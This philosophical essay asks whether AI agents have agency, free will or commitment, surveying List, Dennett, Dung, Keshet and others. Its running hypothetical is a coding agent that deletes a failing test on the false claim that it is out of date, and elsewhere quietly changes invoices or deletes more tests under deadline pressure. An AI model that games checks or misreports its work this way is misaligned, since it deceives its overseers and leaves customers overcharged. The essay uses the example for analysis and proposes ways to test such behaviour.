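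Improvement can also be limited to the situations used in training. Karvonen and colleagues cite a method that improved results by 35 percentage points on questions with planted hints but by only 2 points on more general questions. Their own models, trained on a wide variety of real conversations, did better. They learned to predict whether a change to a prompt would alter their behaviour, even for kinds of prompt they had not seen in training. A company could use the same method on a model that had learned the reasons for a rule, by asking it whether it would still refuse if the patient herself were asking, and then checking its answer by making that request.

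## Should AI systems be counted as agents?

Suppose a company asks an AI agent to move its billing program to a new database, a job that would take a programmer about a week. The agent is a language model inside a program that lets it read files, run commands and keep notes. One of the company's automatic tests fails because the new version rounds some invoices wrongly. The agent could get rid of the failure by fixing the rounding or by deleting the test. It writes that the test is out of date and deletes it.

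An engineer who finds out what an AI agent has done will probably ask why it did it, as she would ask a colleague. Experiments that alter the model's reasoning or instructions could help answer her question. But philosophers who accepted the results might still disagree about whether the agent *acted*, because they disagree about what agency requires.

### Three ways to predict a machine

In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), Daniel Dennett distinguishes three ways of predicting what something will do. From the physical stance, we apply the laws of physics. From the design stance, we rely on what the thing is for, as when we expect an alarm clock to ring at the time we set. From the intentional stance, we ascribe beliefs and desires to it and expect it to act on them. In *On Artificial Moral Agency*, Semler (2025) asks when explaining something's behavior by beliefs and desires shows that it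 has them. If such an explanation only has to be possible, volcanoes qualify, since we can say that they erupt because they want to. If it has to be the only explanation available, people may not qualify, since in principle neuroscience could explain what they do. Semler settles on an intermediate test, close to Dennett's own view, that the explanation has to be useful.

Semler argues that present AI systems fail even this test. ChatGPT's apparent beliefs change with the wording of a question, and its training often explains its answers better than beliefs would. For example, McCoy and colleagues found that language models decode a simple cipher better when the hidden message is a common phrase, and sort words into alphabetical order better than into reverse alphabetical order. If a rule of chess changed, AlphaZero, a program that taught itself the game, would keep breaking the new rule no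 matter how many games it lost, whereas a human player would learn.

This argument is less convincing for the billing agent. If the company announces on Wednesday that all invoices must now be in euros, the agent can read the announcement and change its work. The model predicts likely tokens whatever the agent does, so knowing this doesn't help the engineer guess whether the agent will return to the rounding on Thursday. It would help her to know that the agent's notes list the rounding as unfinished, and that the agent is trying to finish everything on the list. Instability is still a fair worry. If the company gave several copies the same job in different words, and some pursued correct invoices while others pursued only clean test results, it would be hard to say what the agent wants.

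### List's three conditions

Dennett holds that anything "usefully and voluminously predictable from the intentional stance" is by definition an intentional system. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, thinks this leaves agency too much in the eye of the beholder. He treats the success of such explanations as evidence of agency instead, just as the success of explanations that mention gravity is evidence that there is gravity. He then proposes that a system has free will if and only if it meets three conditions:

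- **Intentional agency.** It pursues goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
- **Alternative possibilities.** More than one course of action is open to it.
- **Causal control.** Those states make the difference to what it does. Without the intention it wouldn't have acted, and with the same intention in similar circumstances it would have.

On the first condition, List cites Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann's argument that an accurate picture of the world helps a system predict text, much as it helps a traveller get from Prague to Toronto. Language models may therefore have acquired beliefs, and whether they have is largely an empirical question. The third condition can also be investigated by experiment. If the billing agent would have deleted the test whether or not it believed the test was out of date, that belief made no difference to its action.

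List argues that anything that meets the first condition also meets the second. To explain behaviour by beliefs and desires, we have to assume that the agent had several options, evaluated them and chose one. When the engineer asks why the agent deleted the test rather than repairing the rounding, she is already referring to two options.

If the computer is deterministic, the exact state of its chips on Tuesday fixed what happened next. List replies that what is possible depends on the level of description. Many different chip states fit the description "it wants the job finished and has found a failing test". Some lead to a deletion and others to a repair, so both are possible relative to that description. He thinks this is the level that matters for free will.

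List doesn't ascribe free will to thermostats or chess computers, because a rule that assigns a move to each position explains a chess computer just as well. He also doesn't claim that any current AI system has free will. But in a 2025 paper, Frank Martela uses the same three conditions and concludes that agents built on language models have "functional free will". List dislikes this label because it suggests a lesser kind of freedom than the "physical" kind, and he thinks free will is never a physical property.

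One difficulty is that List is readier to ascribe free will to a system when it is too complex to explain in any other way. Semler points out that people stopped ascribing intentions to the wind once they understood the weather, and that a criterion like this could reward companies for building systems nobody understands. List can answer that describing a system's chips doesn't make a description of its goals false, any more than a complete neuroscience would show that nobody votes for a reason. This is a good answer, but it requires the explanation in terms of goals to identify a pattern that the explanation in terms of chips misses, rather than just being short enough to read.

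### Explaining a choice and facing one

A more serious objection to List's second condition is that the engineer may have supplied the two options in her explanation herself. Even if nothing in the agent ever represented the possibility of repairing the rounding, she could still say, truly, that it deleted the test rather than repairing the rounding, and she could build a model in which it ranks deletion higher. An economist can do the same for a shopper who never noticed the other brand. Explaining what something did as a choice therefore does not show that it faced one.

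The point about levels doesn't remove this difficulty. A rough description of how someone tosses a coin leaves both heads and tails possible, even if physics determines how it lands, but the coin doesn't face a choice. List would agree, because a coin has no beliefs or desires. But then the difference between an agent and a coin lies mostly in the agent's evaluation of its options, and he allows "evaluation" to cover anything from slow deliberation to fast instinct.

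List replies that if we can't explain a system well without treating it as a chooser, we have good evidence that it is one. Someone who wants more may be asking for a mysterious power that people don't have either. The reply is sound if the explanation works *because* of the options it mentions, and the engineer can check whether it does. She can repeat Tuesday's run several times, telling the agent in some runs that the repair would take five minutes and in others that it would take five days. If this affects whether it deletes the test, the possibility of a repair influenced what it did. If nothing about the repair ever makes a difference, she should drop that option from her explanation. List's second condition would be better if it required that the agent represent its options and that how it represents them affect what it does.

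A critic could object that even a system meeting this stronger condition might not face a choice from its own point of view. But only Nadia observes her deliberation from her point of view. Her friend infers that she is making up her mind from what she says and asks, and from how her answer changes when somebody else offers a van. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, point out that people's behaviour never fully settles what they believe and prefer, yet we understand each other well enough to make agreements and form lasting relationships. If no amount of such evidence could show that a machine faces a choice, it is hard to see how the friend could know that Nadia does.

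The critic can partly answer this. The friend makes choices herself, and Nadia's brain and upbringing are similar to hers. Chai and Railton agree that such similarities guide our guesses about each other, and that we are more likely to misunderstand AI systems because they lack them. Words are also weaker evidence of deliberation when they come from a machine. A language model has learned from a vast amount of text by people who were weighing reasons, so it might write "on the other hand" whether or not it was weighing anything.

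These are good reasons to demand more evidence from a machine than from a person. But they don't show that evidence could never be enough, especially since the engineer can rerun what the machine did on Tuesday.

### Agency by degrees

Some philosophers prefer to ask how much agency a system has, and of what kind. Chai and Railton list seven capacities: representing the world and one's options, pursuing goals, forming expectations about how good each option is, deciding, planning, learning from surprises, and doing all this without outside control. A sponge larva that swims towards light and finds a place to settle on a reef has a few of these, as does a robot vacuum cleaner, but a grain of sand in a current has none. The billing agent seems to have all seven to some degree, though learning and independence are doubtful, because the network may stay the same all week while only the notes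 change, and because the company set the goal.

Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, uses five dimensions:

| Dimension | What it involves | The billing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Seeking certain states and returning to them after a disturbance | Goes back to the job after errors |
| Autonomy | Starting one's own activity, and learning instead of relying on what designers built in | Needs someone to start it, then works for days |
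| Efficacy | Affecting the world without somebody else's help | Changes the billing program directly |
| Planning | Making decisions that depend on one another over time | Puts the steps of the move in order |
| Intentionality | Acting for reasons | Disputed |

Dung rated language models low on autonomy and efficacy, but he was rating chatbots that only produce text when someone prompts them. Giving a model tools and a week to work changes those two ratings but doesn't settle how it rates on the last dimension of his account.

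A Kantian requirement of deliberation would fall almost entirely in the last row. According to Dung, a system acts for reasons if it has beliefs and can represent its reasons *as* reasons, reflect on them, and endorse or reject them as a result. He leaves open whether there is a simpler way to act for reasons. In Chai and Railton's scheme, the requirement is not among the seven capacities but among extra ones, such as self-reflection and regulating oneself by norms. On either account, something that never deliberates can be an agent.

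A Kantian could accept this for cats, and perhaps for the billing agent, but would be more reluctant to treat reflection as one more dimension alongside the others. Dung holds that once a system has some minimal goal, it can score high on any of the other dimensions and low on the rest. For a Kantian, being able to ask whether a goal is worth pursuing changes what it is to have a goal. She would also say that a machine could run for years without a prompt and still not be autonomous in Kant's sense, because it acted on no principle it had accepted. Even if she is right, a profile is useful. An engineer needs the first four rows to estimate what damage the agent could do unsupervised, and the fifth to decide whether to try arguing with it.

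Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, reach a very different ranking. They count a bacterium as a basic agent because it constantly adjusts to its surroundings to survive, but they deny that current AI systems are agents. One of their reasons is that these systems don't adapt to new circumstances, which is hard to maintain about a program that changes its approach whenever a test fails. Another is that designers fix the systems' objectives in advance, but a bacterium didn't choose its objective either.

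Formosa and colleagues' comparison with people is more promising. They liken AI systems to people whose values come from an oppressive upbringing and who can't revise them. Values can come from outside and still be one's own, so the important part of the comparison is the inability to revise them. This inability is a reason to deny that the billing agent is fully autonomous, but not to rank it below a bacterium.

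### Is sampling a kind of choosing?

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that language models lack the kind of agency that moral responsibility requires. A responsible agent must be able to commit itself, which means taking an action as its own and being prepared to justify or repudiate it. Someone who hurts a bystander during an epileptic seizure makes no such commitment. Keshet also holds that an agent can commit itself only if its thoughts mean something to it. A thermometer that reads 22°C is about the temperature only because people read it that way, and a wrong reading makes it faulty rather than mistaken. He thinks a language model's words likewise have meaning only because people interpret them, and that picking tokens at random varies the output without making the model its author.

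Keshet is right that a random selection isn't a choice. Suppose the model gives a probability of 60% to a token that begins a repair and 40% to one that begins a deletion, and a random number selects the deletion. The network calculated those probabilities before the selection, and it may have done so by processing considerations for and against each option. The company could also remove the randomness by always taking the most likely token, and Keshet wouldn't count that as choosing either. So his argument depends on the claim that the calculation is only a matter of statistical patterns. Semler, who agrees that present systems aren't agents, cites a warning by Raphaël Millière and Cameron Buckner against this sort of inference, which is like concluding that a piano can't produce harmony because it can be described as hammers striking strings.

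The claim about meaning rests partly on how language models learn, which is from text, where words are connected only to other words. Semler retells a thought experiment by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller about a clever octopus that taps the telegraph line between two islands. It learns the patterns in the messages well enough to impersonate one of the islanders. But when the other islander is in danger and asks how to make a weapon from the materials he has, the octopus can't help, because it has never come across such things.

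The billing agent is better placed than the octopus, at least with software, because when it writes "the test fails", it can run the test and find out whether it was wrong. A thermometer can't do this. This ability may still not be enough for the words to mean something *to the agent*, but Keshet doesn't say what observation would show that they do.

Keshet's best example concerns commitment. A model may argue in one conversation that people ought to keep their promises and in another justify breaking one, without being able to reconcile the two or treat either as binding. Suppose the billing agent writes on Monday that it won't change how invoices look to customers, and on Thursday it changes them without mentioning this. Keshet could fairly say that it never committed to anything. But if it noticed the conflict and either undid the change or explained why it should no longer keep to what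 it wrote, it would be doing some of what he says such systems can't do. Sampling tokens is compatible with both, so we have to look at how the agent behaves to find out which it does.

### Putting commitment to the test

In *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, Fleig-Goldstein (2026) proposes that a system has a normative commitment to a goal if and only if it has a "meta-reflective capacity" towards that goal. This is the ability to keep pursuing the goal as well as the system's limitations allow when those limitations change, switching methods where necessary. To test for this capacity, an experimenter picks a goal, makes it harder or easier for the system to achieve, and sees whether the system adapts.

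GPT-3 would say that 3 + 3 = 6 but agree that it was 7 if the user insisted, whereas GPT-4 kept to 6. Fleig-Goldstein counts this as a genuine but limited commitment to getting sums right. By contrast, some image generators asked for a room with no elephant drew an elephant, apologised when the user complained, and then drew another. The strength of a commitment depends on what defeats it. A vegan who would eat meat only if she were starving is more committed than one who would also eat it to be polite. But if one vegan would eat meat only if she were starving and another only to be polite, neither is more committed than the other.

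The engineer could reduce how much text the billing agent can take in at once and see whether it starts to keep better notes. She could tell it, falsely, that a manager has approved the wrong totals, or give it an extra day and see whether it restores the test. If it responds to a tighter deadline by deleting more and more tests, it is committed to getting clean test results and not to getting the invoices right, which its results under ordinary conditions might never show.

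Fleig-Goldstein accepts that, on his account, a toaster that ordered its own bread online would be committed to making toast, and that even a stream flowing round obstacles might have something like a very weak commitment. He adds that weak commitments don't make anything a responsible agent. But the stream example suggests that the test measures persistence rather than responsiveness to reasons. Suppose the billing agent discovers on Friday that the new database would expose customers' bank details. A sensible programmer would stop work, but stopping counts as failure if the goal is to finish the move.

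Fleig-Goldstein could say that the real goal is to finish the move unless this would harm customers, which is how he treats a vegan who makes an exception for starvation. But nobody can list every exception in advance. To recognise a new one, the agent must ask whether the goal still gives it a reason to act, and Kantians think an agent must be able to ask this question.

An engineer could test for this ability too. She would put the agent in situations that its instructions don't cover, where something counts against the goal itself. In one, the exposed bank details are real, and in another, they are invented test data. Suppose the agent stops in the first case and carries on in the second. If it also criticises one of its own standards in the light of others, and changes its behaviour accordingly in many unfamiliar situations, it would have a good claim to the ability in Dung's fifth row.

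Kant's argument applies to any being that has to act under the idea of freedom. Evidence that the agent reasons about what to do, and that its reasoning determines what it does, is directly relevant to whether it is such a being, even if a Kantian might say that the agent was still only behaving as if it deliberated.

### What depends on the answer

Suppose 3,000 customers pay too much because the test is gone. Even if the agent has free will in List's sense, it isn't necessarily to blame, because List thinks only moral agents can be responsible. In his view, great apes probably have free will but aren't moral agents. Keshet holds that the responsibility stays with the people who design, deploy and use such systems. Chai and Railton mostly agree for the near future, but think this may not work if a self-driving car that has passed every safety test causes an accident even though the person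 supervising it took proper care. In such cases, they suggest, the law could treat AI agents somewhat like corporations, which can be fined or broken up without anyone assuming that they have a unified mind or moral feelings.

The comparison is harder to apply to the billing agent. A corporation has a name, property and a registered address, whereas the same model may run in thousands of copies, and its maker may replace it next month. A penalty would also have to deprive the agent of something that matters to its goals. Chai and Railton recognise that identifying the agent responsible is an unsolved problem. Until someone solves it, punishing the agent could easily let a company avoid paying.

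Semler concludes instead that it is wrong to delegate moral decisions to systems that aren't moral agents, even if their decisions are reliable. If the company lets the billing agent decide which of the poorest customers should get their money back first, what should have been a moral action becomes mere behaviour.

An agent can be open to criticism without deserving blame. Fleig-Goldstein classifies failures by their causes. A driver who misses a speed sign because another car is overtaking dangerously has an excuse. One who misses it because she is upset about work deserves a ticket, and one who is repeatedly drunk should lose her licence. He thinks people will have to make new distinctions for failures peculiar to AI, such as losing track of what was in the middle of a long document.

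If the engineer tells the billing agent that it shouldn't have deleted the test, an apology is weak evidence that the agent answers to criticism. It would be stronger evidence if the agent restored the test, looked for others it had deleted on the same grounds, and defended any deletions that were justified. GPT-3, which gave way to every correction, wasn't answering to criticism, and neither was the image generator that produced a second elephant. If the billing agent can't do more than that, the engineer would be better off rewriting its instructions than arguing with it.

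Whether an agent has moral status, meaning that it matters morally for its own sake, is a separate question. On the view that Dung calls dominant, moral status depends on sentience, the capacity for pleasant and unpleasant experiences. Agency alone doesn't establish sentience. List points out that we can conceive of a being that makes choices but experiences nothing, and of one that has experiences but controls nothing. Semler argues that even moral agency doesn't require consciousness, while Formosa and colleagues hold that moral status does. If both are right, machines could one day have duties to us although we have none to them, the reverse of our relation to babies.

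Other philosophers think that some form of agency could be enough for moral status without consciousness. Dung doesn't take a side, but his dimensions help to identify which form. The best candidate is the ability to reflect on one's interests and endorse them. Merely pursuing goals is too little, since bacteria do that, and long-term planning gives a system more interests that others could frustrate but doesn't show that those interests matter. If the ability to reflect and endorse is enough, whether the company wrongs the billing agent by shutting it down on Wednesday could depend on whether the agent endorses its aim of finishing the job. On the dominant view, it depends on whether the agent can feel anything, and the quality of its work on Monday and Tuesday is very little evidence about that.
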